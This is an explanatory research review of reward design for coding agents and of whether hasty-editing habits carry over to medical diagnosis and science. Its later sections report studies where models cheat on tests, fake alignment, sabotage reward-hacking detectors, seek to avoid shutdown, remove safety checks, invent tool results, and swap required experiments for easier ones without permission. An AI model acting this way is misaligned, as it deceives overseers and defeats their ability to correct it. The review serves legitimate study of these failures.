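An older idea avoids paying for repetition. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed giving each situation a score, called a potential, and rewarding the agent for changes in it. Without discounting, the reward for step t is:

r_t = Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)

Here Φ_t is the potential after step t, such as the share of failing tests that now pass. An agent that breaks a test and then repairs it loses some reward and gets the same amount back. Rereading a file leaves the potential unchanged, so it earns nothing. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one.

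According to Li and Shi's summary of the main theorem, rewards of this kind leave the best possible behavior unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. A badly chosen potential may slow learning, but it can't make endless searching the best strategy. Likewise, if editing first is the best strategy under the outcome reward, it remains so after the potential-based reward is added. On tasks where investigating leads to a higher outcome reward, the most the extra reward can do is help an agent discover this sooner.

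### SWE-MILE's progress score, worked through

SWE-MILE, the method of Cui and colleagues, combines two potentials. The navigation potential measures how much the agent has seen of the files relevant to the task. Each relevant file scores 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has displayed its contents. The average score over all relevant files has a weight of 0.05.

The verification potential, which has a weight of 0.2, is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, minus half the share of pass-to-pass tests that have broken, minus a further 0.1 if any have broken.

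Take an invented task with two relevant files, two fail-to-pass tests and 50 pass-to-pass tests:

| Step | Potential afterward | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A search lists one relevant file | 0.005 | +0.005 |
| 2. The agent reads that file | 0.025 | +0.020 |
| 3. It reads the same file again | 0.025 | 0 |
| 4. It runs a script that reproduces the fault | 0.025 | 0 |
| 5. An edit repairs one of the two failing tests | 0.125 | +0.100 |
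| 6. Another edit breaks one of the 50 other tests | 0.103 | −0.022 |
| 7. A third edit repairs everything | 0.225 | +0.122 |

Reproducing the fault receives no direct reward, because the script reveals no new relevant file and changes no test result. But SWE-MILE also gives every step a share of later rewards, starting at 18% of the next step's reward and shrinking by a tenth with each further step. In the example, the reproduction receives about 0.032 this way and the pointless second reading receives 0.029, so a useful experiment gets hardly more of this credit than whatever else the agent did shortly before a successful edit.

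The two versions of the missing-order bug show the same limitation. When the fault is in the paging function, the guessing agent and the careful agent both open the right file and make the failing test pass, so each earns 0.05 for navigation and 0.2 for verification. When the fault is in the loading code, the careful agent earns more because it finds the right file. But it earns nothing directly for the experiment that led it there, which was printing how many orders reached the paging function.

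The rewards are also small compared with the outcome advantage SWE-MILE adds them to. In the earlier example, where four of ten attempts pass, every step of a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.44. The 0.02 reward for reading a relevant file raises that step's advantage to −0.42 before backward credit. The update therefore still makes the reading less likely, though its push against that step is slightly weaker than against the others. The milestone rewards don't help on the hardest bugs, because Cui and colleagues drop tasks on which every attempt fails.

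The 1999 guarantee doesn't strictly apply to SWE-MILE, because SWE-MILE adds each step's credit to that step's advantage instead of using the total reward over the rest of the attempt. So it could, in principle, train an agent to investigate even when that isn't the best strategy.

Measuring verification progress requires running the hidden tests during the attempt. The training system repeats each of the agent's changes in a second copy of the repository and runs the tests there, without showing the agent the results. In one training run, it did this about four times in an average attempt of 47 turns. These checks added about two seconds of waiting per attempt, while the model took more than five minutes to generate its output.

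### What the milestone rewards achieved

Cui and colleagues trained versions of their 9-billion-parameter agent with parts of the reward removed:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% |
| SWE-MILE without milestone rewards | 59.4% | 34.7% |
| SWE-MILE without verification reward | 60.7% | 35.8% |
| SWE-MILE without backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% |
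| SWE-MILE without navigation reward | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% |

The milestone rewards add 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro in the fairest comparison, which is between the full method and the version without them. The navigation reward, the only part that directly concerns investigation, adds 1.8 points on Verified and 1.3 on Pro. Feedback on whether edits repair or break tests adds about twice as much.

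The smaller gaps are uncertain. Cui and colleagues tested each version every five training steps and reported its best result, which favors versions with lucky checkpoints. They also don't say how much results vary between training runs. The benefit of the milestone rewards as a whole looks more reliable, since removing them lowers scores by a similar amount on both benchmarks.

The agent rewarded for navigation took 81.8 turns on SWE-bench Verified, about as many as before training, while the agent trained with plain GRPO took 113.5. The navigation-rewarded agent may have found the right files faster or spent fewer turns repairing its own bad edits. The published measurements don't include when the agent first edited or how often it reproduced the issue, so the experiment shows that rewarding navigation can help an agent succeed, but not that it makes the agent look more carefully before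 editing.

Success rose and then fell as the weights on the process rewards increased, especially for verification. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong process rewards suppress exploration, which would make them less useful for encouraging investigation.

### Letting the model compare its own attempts

A language model can read an agent's whole attempt and try to judge whether it used evidence well, which a list of relevant files can't show. The model judges the attempt against written criteria called a rubric. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses the model being trained as the judge.

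The model makes eight attempts at each task, then compares pairs of attempts that had the same test result. For each comparison, it is given the issue, the human fix and a shortened record of each attempt that omits the private reasoning. It picks the better attempt and marks it as slightly, clearly or strongly better. A statistical procedure turns these choices into a ranking, and the ranking into rewards between −0.15 and +0.15. The range is narrow enough that every passing attempt still scores higher than every failing one.

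With this method, a model can learn from a task even when all eight attempts fail. An attempt that found the right code and ran an informative check might get +0.15, and an aimless one −0.15, whereas the outcome reward would score them the same. The model can therefore learn from the hard tasks that SWE-MILE discards.

On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 33.2% of tasks after 270 training steps with the behavioral reward and 31.0% without it. After 400 steps, the rates were 34.7% and 32.1%. A 32-billion-parameter model improved by 1.1 points. Random rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, so the gain seems to depend on what the judge preferred. The gains were modest, but they appeared at both model sizes and on two other benchmarks.

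The behavioral reward hardly changed what the agent did before editing. Over 1,500 attempts each, the 14-billion-parameter agent trained with the reward opened a relevant file before its first edit 74.8% of the time, and the one trained without it did so 73.3% of the time, a gap smaller than its standard error. (The 46.5% baseline given earlier was an error; that figure measures how often searches led to edits.) The first edit came at step 5.24 on average with the reward and 5.33 without it. The agent trained with the reward searched less, 4.06 times per attempt instead of 4.74, but read slightly more files. The agent that Du and colleagues trained on test results alone doubled the number of files it explored before its first edit.

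The choice of which attempts to judge may explain part of this. The rubric for passing attempts covers whether the agent used evidence "to narrow uncertainty before changing code", which separates a diagnosis from a lucky guess when both pass. But the main version of the method judges only failed attempts, and the rubric for those covers useful evidence without requiring it to come before the edit.

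Judging only failures was a practical choice. It gave a success rate of 33.2%, compared with 32.0% for judging only passes and 33.1% for judging both, which required more comparisons. The behavior counts cover only the failures-only version. Counting what agents did before editing in the other two would take little work and would directly test whether a process reward can discourage lucky guesses.

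*SWE-TRACE* also scores attempts against a rubric. Cui and colleagues say that one model writes a rubric for each issue, a trained scorer grades the attempt, and training combines the grade with the test result. In their reproduction, a ready-made 27-billion-parameter Qwen model both wrote the rubrics and graded the attempts. The agent trained this way solved 60.5% of SWE-bench Verified and 36.6% of SWE-bench Pro, more than with plain GRPO on both benchmarks but less than with SWE-MILE. It also took slightly more turns than with plain GRPO, 117.3 on SWE-bench Verified. The extra turns could reflect more investigation or just more rechecking.

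### How good does the judge have to be?

The self-judging model was not an especially reliable judge. On samples of 200 comparisons, its agreement with a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, was generally around 0.6 to 0.7 (macro F1), with some decline late in training. Coin flips would score about 0.5. Judging added about 20% to the training time, but the agent did better after 270 steps with judging than after 400 without it, so the extra time was probably worthwhile.

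Li and Shi had much less success when they let a model judge itself. In a customer-service experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model flagged its own rule violations and was penalized for each. It caught every violation, and only about 6% of its flags were wrong. But agents trained this way still committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 when a simple program applied the same rules. Keeping the judge fixed during training didn't help, so the problem wasn't that the judge changed along with the agent.

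The results may differ because the judges have different jobs. Choosing the better of two attempts is easier than deciding whether an action broke a rule, and the judge in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* can consult the human fix. That judge's small rewards also supplement a test result, while Li and Shi tested their judge on tasks where every attempt failed and its penalties were the main signal. The models and tasks differ too, so this explanation is only a guess. Still, a judge that looks accurate when tested on its own can make a poor training reward.

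### Penalties for skipping a step

A program can check the rule "Read a file before you change it" without a judge. Li and Shi's method, RLVP, penalizes the action that breaks such a rule and gives a credit to the action that satisfies it. It keeps the outcome reward and scales it separately from the rule-based rewards so that neither overwhelms the other. The full method also includes a few scripted demonstrations of the desired behavior and phases out the rule-based rewards once the agent complies.

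Agents trained only on outcomes broke the rules in nearly every episode. In models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the full recipe cut violations to nearly zero while task success stayed high. This is good evidence that training can teach agents to look first when a program can verify that they did. However, the tasks were artificial, and this kind of rule only checks that the agent opened the file, which the guessing agent in the paging example also did.

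Rewarding steps has had less encouraging results in bug fixing. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to repair artificial bugs in real projects, first with outcome rewards alone, under which it took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. They also tried adding rewards for running tests and making edits, and penalties for editing without testing or repeating a failed command. Productive actions then rose to 6.5 per attempt in one run and 11.4 in another, and the number of test runs reached 7.6 and 12.9. The agent solved essentially no bugs with or without the added rewards.

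Li and Shi acknowledge that some of this increase is to be expected, since the reward gave credit for tests and edits. They regard the drop in penalized behavior as more independent evidence, but the reward targeted that behavior too. The experiment establishes that a process reward can change an agent's habits when the outcome reward gives no signal, but it can't show whether the new habits were useful.

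They also considered a progress score based on tests, similar to SWE-MILE's verification potential. Of 48 SWE-bench tasks with fixes in a single file, two-thirds had only one failing test, so the share of tests repaired was no more informative than the final result. On the remaining third, none of the 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model repaired any tests. Such a score can help training only once the agent sometimes makes partial progress. Test progress was useful in the SWE-MILE experiments, probably because the agent already solved more than half of SWE-bench Verified before training.

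Rewards also can't reinforce a step that never happens. In another of Li and Shi's tasks, an agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. Otherwise, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, and every method that relied only on rewards failed. Adding a single demonstration raised the success rate to 100%.

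Reproducing bugs should be easier to reinforce. The agent that Du and colleagues trained reproduced the failure before editing in 6.7% of its early attempts. If that rate were the same on every task, about two-thirds of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one reproduction that a process reward could reinforce.

### Making reproduction an outcome

Another approach is to make reproducing the bug a task with its own pass-or-fail reward. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model in two roles. The BugFixer writes a patch and earns a reward if the project's tests pass. The TestWriter reads the issue and writes a test that should expose the bug. It earns a reward only if the test fails on the original code and passes with the human-written fix applied.

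To earn the reward, a test must fail before the fix and pass after it. For the loading bug, a good test would load a file without a final line break and check that all ten orders appear. A test with a misspelled function name would also fail on the faulty code, but it would keep failing after the fix and earn nothing. Google's test-writing agent often produced tests that failed both before and after the fix, a weakness the TestWriter's reward directly addresses. Wrong reproduction tests sometimes led other agents to ruin their patches.

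The model's rate of valid tests rose steadily during training, but some incomplete tests also earned the reward. In one Django task, the model's test checked only one of the two places it should have checked. The test failed before the fix and passed afterward, so it earned the full reward, but a patch that fixed only that one place would also have passed. Yang and colleagues note that the measured improvement therefore overstates the real one.

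The tests were still useful for choosing between patches. The model solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per task. Generating 40 of each and picking the patch that did best on the model's own tests raised this to 60.4%. Even choosing among three patches with three tests worked better than a majority vote among 40 patches.

This training teaches a model how to write a reproduction test but not when to write one, because a fixed workflow runs the TestWriter every time. The model writes the test in a single response without running anything. Yang and colleagues turned the model into an agent that chooses its own steps by training it to imitate about 5,000 recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The resulting agent solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

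The earlier training carried over to some extent. Before the agent had rerun any tests, its first patch was correct in 605 cases across three runs of the benchmark, compared with 484 for an agent that had only the imitation training. Yang and colleagues left the separate effect of the test-writing skill for future work. Their scaffold also included an instruction to reproduce the error, so the result doesn't show whether a model with this skill would reproduce bugs without being told to.

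### Scoring steps while the agent runs

Developers can also use a step scorer without training the agent on it. *SWE-TRACE* uses its scorer both to train the agent and to discard weak actions while the agent is working. *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) tested run-time scoring alone. Its scorer was a language model trained on more than 15,000 steps from recorded attempts. Hand-written rules scored those steps, giving higher scores for opening relevant files, changing the right file, getting good test results and avoiding repetition. At each step, the agent proposed several actions and carried out the one with the highest score.

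On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini averaged 12.2 steps with the scorer and 15.2 without it. Its success rate was lower with the scorer, 51% compared with 57%, but a six-point difference on only 100 tasks could easily be due to chance. The scorer also raised the average cost per task from about 3 cents to 5, because scoring several candidates takes more computation than generating one action.

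The scores themselves are stronger evidence of a problem. Steps in solved tasks averaged 0.489, and steps in unsolved tasks averaged 0.482. Scores this close can't guide an agent toward success, although they can still push it toward actions that look productive. Dihan and Khan suggest that the scorer favored patches that made sense locally but were incomplete. Training an agent on the same scores would probably make this worse, because the agent would learn which actions get high scores.

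### Investigation as a ritual

An agent rewarded for appearing to investigate may learn to keep up the appearance without investigating. It could open a file it has already decided to edit, or write a "reproduction" script that prints an error no matter what the code does. The agent that kept running `grep` is an extreme case. Li and Shi saw milder cases, in which agents that had already mastered a task kept optimizing for rules such as reading before writing, at the expense of the result. In an airline customer-service task, agents avoided breaking general rules about confirming risky actions by not taking those actions.

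SWE-MILE prevents an agent from collecting the same reward twice, but the agent can still earn the full navigation credit by displaying a relevant file and ignoring its contents. Navigation credit totals at most 0.05, so the agent gains little by doing this. However, a reward that small may also be too small to change the agent's behavior.

In the two-strategy model, investigating first raised the pass rate by 0.02 for a bug in plain sight, but the extra steps reduced the reward by 0.03, so training favored editing first. An additional reward of 0.02 for investigating would make training favor investigating first. But it would also apply to bugs where investigation makes no difference, and the agent would learn to take the same steps there, even though they don't help. To avoid this, the reward would have to depend on whether the evidence was needed, which is much harder to check than whether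 the agent opened a file.

### Dependence on a known fix

Most of these methods use the human fix during training. SWE-MILE can take its list of relevant files from the files that the fix changed, the judge in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* reads the fix, and computing the TestWriter's reward requires running the fix. The agent doesn't see the fix, so the answer isn't leaked, but relying on the fix limits these methods to tasks that somebody has already solved. It also means that they define good investigation by one particular solution.

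This can leave useful work unrewarded. A programmer may need to read a function's callers to understand what it should do, even if the fix doesn't touch them. Ruling out code that looked like the source of the bug is also progress, but it earns no navigation credit. The judge has more freedom to reward such work because it is instructed to ignore superficial similarity to a known patch. However, seeing that patch may still bias it toward agents that happened to edit the same lines.

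The dependence matters most when the right response is to change nothing. If a bug is already fixed, no files need changing and no tests fail, so calculating either of SWE-MILE's potentials would require dividing by zero. No valid reproduction test can exist either, so the TestWriter would fail every time. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because a program can check whether an agent tried to trigger the fault before editing, whether or not the fault appeared. To reward the agent for then leaving the code alone, developers would also need to include such tasks in training and count an empty patch as a success.

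## Does the habit carry over to work other than coding?

A model that learns on software tasks to act before it checks might do the same when it diagnoses a patient or runs an experiment. No published study appears to test this directly by training a model on code and comparing how much it investigates in other work before and after. The closest experiments train models on mathematics or question answering. In some, training made models more likely to answer unrelated questions that have no answer.

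Some studies find that models trained to cheat on tests also become more willing to deceive users or disable safety checks. These studies are not evidence that hasty editing carries over to other work, because an agent that guesses the location of a bug is not deceiving anyone. A model could become hasty in all its work without becoming dishonest.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favors an answer

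*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on exams. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer, a blank or "I don't know" scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is never worse on average than not answering. Coding agents face the same incentive when submitting no patch scores 0, the same as submitting a wrong one.

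This argument compares guessing with saying nothing. An agent with tools can also look for evidence first, which raises p, so the scoring rule favors investigating over guessing when extra steps aren't penalized.

Training on text alone can also produce confident errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model should make them even before any reinforcement learning. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

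### Training on questions that all have answers

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that can't be properly answered as asked. In one question, a user gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The right response is to abstain, which includes asking for the missing fact or pointing out the problem.

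Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This widely quoted figure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because both models were trained to imitate other models' reasoning. Tülu 3 allows a better comparison because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded correct answers in mathematics and compliance with checkable instructions, but for questions with missing context it had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model was trained on example responses.

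The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while thinking but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that such models can detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly recognized that a bug was already fixed but edited the code anyway.

The cleanest experiment on training comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on unanswerable mathematics problems and factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Training cut the rate of "I don't know" responses by more than 80% in some cases. In a second version, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable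 ones, made mostly by removing a needed fact or making it vague, and rewarded the models for answering those with "I don't know".

The table shows how often each trained model said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions.

| Model | Mathematics, standard training | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual, standard training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
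| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The factual questions are unrelated to competition mathematics, so the habit did transfer to a different kind of task. It arose because the standard training never rewarded "I don't know", just as coding training never rewards an empty patch when every task contains a bug. The remedy suggests that mixing some already-fixed bugs into an agent's training could reduce needless edits.

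The recovery on factual questions may be smaller than it looks, because Shi and colleagues included no answerable ones in their tests. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would therefore score 100%. On answerable mathematics problems, the altered training lowered accuracy by at most 5 points on four of the five test sets and by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, which has only 40 problems.

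Stated confidence matters too, because an agent that is too sure of its first idea has little reason to check it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions from supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the needed evidence. On six other sets of questions, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after. A gap of 0.40 means, for example, claiming 90% confidence and being right half the time.

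With another reward, the gap on the same six sets was only 0.21. This reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts (q − c)², where q is the model's stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence and −0.04 if it stated 20%. Ordinary training made the model slightly more overconfident in unfamiliar areas. Training that targeted overconfidence had a much larger effect there, so good habits may carry over at least as well as bad ones.

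### Using tools that are not there

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions they could answer only with a particular tool they didn't have. For example, a model asked for the current time in a village might invent a clock function and report its output. This is closer to editing without evidence than a wrong answer in mathematics is, because the model acts as if it had observed something.

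Training a Qwen model on mathematics alone made it invent tools more often, although the training involved no tools. Training on tool use raised the rate much more, from 34.8% to 90.2% of cases in which no tools were available. But when Yin and colleagues repeated the tool-use training without asking the model to reason before acting, the rate rose only to 41.4%. They conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning itself.

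That conclusion needs some caution, because the version without reasoning also learned much less. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the version with reasoning, and it might have invented more tools if it had learned as much. Tests on two newer Qwen models whose reasoning can be turned on and off also support the conclusion. Turning reasoning on raised the rate at which they invented tools without any further training, though sometimes only by a few points.

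*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports an encouraging result from an experiment of this kind that did start from coding. The researchers trained two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family on the same programming tasks, one with a weak grader that did not detect test tampering and the other with a strict grader. They measured how often each copy confidently answered questions that required tools it lacked. That rate rose during training with the weak grader and fell during training with the strict one.

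So reinforcement learning on code didn't make this model answer more recklessly in general. When the grader accepted only honest solutions, the model became more careful about what it couldn't know. The comparison covers only one model and doesn't measure how much that model investigates before acting. Still, it suggests that the quality of the tests may affect both what agents learn in coding and what carries over to other work.

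### Penalizing wrong answers

If rewards teach models to guess, changing the rewards should reduce guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes a method called reinforced hesitation, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 83% for λ = 5.

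Telling models about such a penalty has little effect. Eleven leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer as high as 100 points. Training worked much better. On logic puzzles, it cut a small model's share of wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained mainly on the hard puzzles. At λ = 20, however, the model stopped answering altogether.

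To see whether the caution would carry over, Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on short medical questions and tested them on long patient descriptions from another exam.

| Penalty λ | Short questions answered | Correct when answering | Patient cases answered | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
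| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

The caution carried over to a new format, but both exams are medical and multiple-choice. It also has a serious drawback, since at λ = 5 the model leaves more than nine in ten questions unanswered. An agent that could order a test or look something up would have a better option than leaving the question blank.

The same penalty could encourage investigation in coding agents, though nobody seems to have tried it. If an agent always submits a patch, a penalty of λ for a wrong patch multiplies the expected gain from investigating by 1 + λ. In the earlier example of a bug in plain sight, λ = 1 would double the gain to 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 penalty for the extra steps.

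### Diagnosing patients

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model in simulations where it could ask for findings one at a time before choosing an action. Each question carried a penalty, and the main reward came only at the end. They compare the model's decision about what to ask before acting to a coding agent's decision about what to inspect before editing.

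Training on the outcome alone often raised the average reward, but the model learned to decide too soon, sometimes after a single question. In one simulated case of severe abdominal pain, the best possible strategy gathers four findings before ordering emergency treatment. The model trained only on the outcome decided after one, while a model also rewarded for questions that reduced uncertainty asked four and chose the right treatment.

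In another run, the model first learned from examples to gather information carefully. Reinforcement learning then made it ask fewer questions, which raised the average reward but made it worse on high-risk cases. The edit-first hypothesis predicts this kind of change in coding agents, where an outcome reward removes a careful habit the model already had. Because questions were penalized, the result also fits the theory that training reduces investigation when steps are penalized. The diagnosis test set contained only two high-risk cases, so the results on rare emergencies are tentative.

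Rewarding investigation helped in a larger experiment. In *MedAction* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model rewarded only for a correct final diagnosis scored 69% on one benchmark and 64% on a harder one. Adding a reward for ordering appropriate tests raised the scores to as much as 77% and 73%. These gains are larger than those from most process rewards in coding, perhaps because a model can learn little about a medical case until it orders a test.

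Both experiments train and test models on medicine, so they show that the habit can form outside coding, but not that it carries over from one field to another. Tests of finished models don't show this either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and told five leading models that they could abstain. The models still chose an option about 70% of the time. A prompt that stressed safety lowered this to about 48%.

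The same models were more selective with questions from patients. When a question lacked important details and contained no sign of danger, they answered too soon in 73% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When it suggested an emergency, they did so in 5% to 36%. A general habit of answering first would not produce such a large difference, so the models must be responding to cues about when caution matters.

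*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models medical cases piece by piece and told them to wait until they had enough information. More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. On one set of cases, OpenAI's o4-mini got 76.3% of its first answers right, compared with 95.3% when it saw the whole case at once.

But the models could revise their answers as more evidence arrived, and o4-mini's final answers were 93.6% correct. Its early answers did little lasting harm, just as an early edit does little harm if the agent goes on to test it. Med42-v2-70B, a medical model from 2024, recovered less well. It got 38.5% of its first answers right and 68.3% of its final ones, compared with 86.3% when it saw everything at once. Withholding the question until the end raised its final score to 79.0%. The model predates the widespread use of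 reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so models can rush to a diagnosis without that training.

### Running experiments

Scientific work requires the same cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test that Zeller recommends for debugging. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for this cycle in more than 25,000 runs by agents working on problems such as identifying unknown chemicals and simulating molecules. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. In 53%, the agent made a claim without designing a test for it. The agent revised a belief after evidence contradicted it in only 26% of the runs.

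Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in the same style whatever the task requires, but their figures show some adjustment. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on tasks that mainly involved following a known procedure, compared with 60% on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. The labels behind these figures also come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under study.

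GPT-4o, another of the three models, was released before OpenAI's first reasoning models, but the overall structure of its reasoning was similar to that of the newer models. This makes it less likely that recent training on checkable tasks caused the problem. Language models may instead be generally poor at using evidence, and training on test results may do little to correct this.

Agents that investigate thoroughly can still stop too soon. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes agents working on open research problems with no time limit and up to five retries. They accepted limited checks as proof that they had met broader requirements, and they replaced required experiments with fewer or easier ones without permission. The coding agents that inherited unfinished work, saw the existing tests pass and submitted it unchanged made a similar mistake.

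### From cheating on tests to deception and sabotage

The best-known evidence for a broader change in behavior comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues started with a model trained only on text. They taught it ways to cheat on coding tests, through either invented documents or the prompt, and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be passed with those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

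After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped. It cheated as much as ever, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Apparently, the misbehavior had spread because the model had learned to see itself as breaking the rules.

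*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread after much simpler training. The researchers trained models to imitate about a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a flawed scoring rule. GPT-4.1 then expressed wishes to rule as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested two models that had learned to cheat, and both scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. One was the o3-mini model trained with the weak grader, and it was cheating in about 80% of attempts by the end of training. The other was GPT-4o, trained to imitate 6,000 examples of cheating on software tests. Models trained to give bad medical or legal advice scored well above 0% on the same measure.

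The studies' results are more alike than this 0% suggests. The main measure uses 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so a wish for more power doesn't count. When Wang and colleagues looked for subtler problems, they found that both cheating models more often claimed to know things they could only have learned with tools they didn't have. Both were also more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. That second result is close to the sabotage Anthropic found, and a conversation-only test would have missed it.

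The starting model also seems to matter. Anthropic began with a model that had no safety training, while GPT-4o was a finished product. Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o trained without examples of refusing harmful requests. Before further training, it gave misaligned answers to 7% of the questions. Some kinds of further training, including training to imitate cheating, raised that rate as much as threefold, but only in areas where the model already misbehaved. The training examples may explain part of the remaining difference, since those in *School of Reward Hacks* covered writing as well as code, while OpenAI's covered only software tests.

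Researchers at Meta repeated the first half of Anthropic's experiment in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). They trained four open-weight models on programming problems with tests that could be bypassed, and all four learned to bypass them. The cheating then spread to models that had no such training but saw the cheaters' code. After seeing ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 85% of its own programs, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. These results show that a bad habit can pass from one agent to another through shared work, without further training, but they concern only cheating on code and don't settle whether cheating leads to sabotage.

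This evidence gives little reason to expect deception from an agent that merely edits too soon. Anthropic's remedy suggests that the spread depends on whether the model treats its behavior as forbidden. If so, rewarding an honest guess that passes the tests should not cause that spread.

### Reasons to expect limited transfer

Skills learned in this kind of training carry over easily to other fields. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training a model on mathematics raised its score on a set of short programming problems from 58.5% to about 83%, although the training included almost no programming. A habit such as editing before reading may not carry over as easily, because it depends on the tools and instructions at hand, while better reasoning helps with every task.

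An agent's work habits can be closely tied to one setting. LinkedIn's build-repair agent lost nearly all its advantage in the company's full system, and Claude 4 Sonnet's behavior varied greatly between scaffolds. A habit that disappears when the scaffold changes is unlikely to carry over to work as different from coding as talking with a patient.

General-purpose models train on many kinds of task. If some of those tasks reward looking things up or admitting ignorance, they can counteract what the model learns from code, and even a small share of them may be enough. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, including one unanswerable problem in ten reversed most of the damage in three of the four models. An agent trained only on GitHub issues doesn't have this protection.

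The same researchers also found the strongest counterexample. Models that became unwilling to say "I don't know" in mathematics also became unwilling to say it about unrelated facts. However, that habit only involves avoiding one phrase, which fits almost any question. Skipping an investigation means leaving out a series of steps, which differ from one kind of work to another.

An inexpensive, direct test would be to have Together AI's DeepSWE and the Qwen model it was trained from diagnose patients in a simulation like the one Murphy and Saenz built, with no penalty for asking questions. If DeepSWE asked for fewer findings than the Qwen model and missed more diagnoses as a result, the habit would have carried over. DeepSWE might instead ask for more findings, because an agent that has learned to track down hidden bugs has practiced looking for causes.
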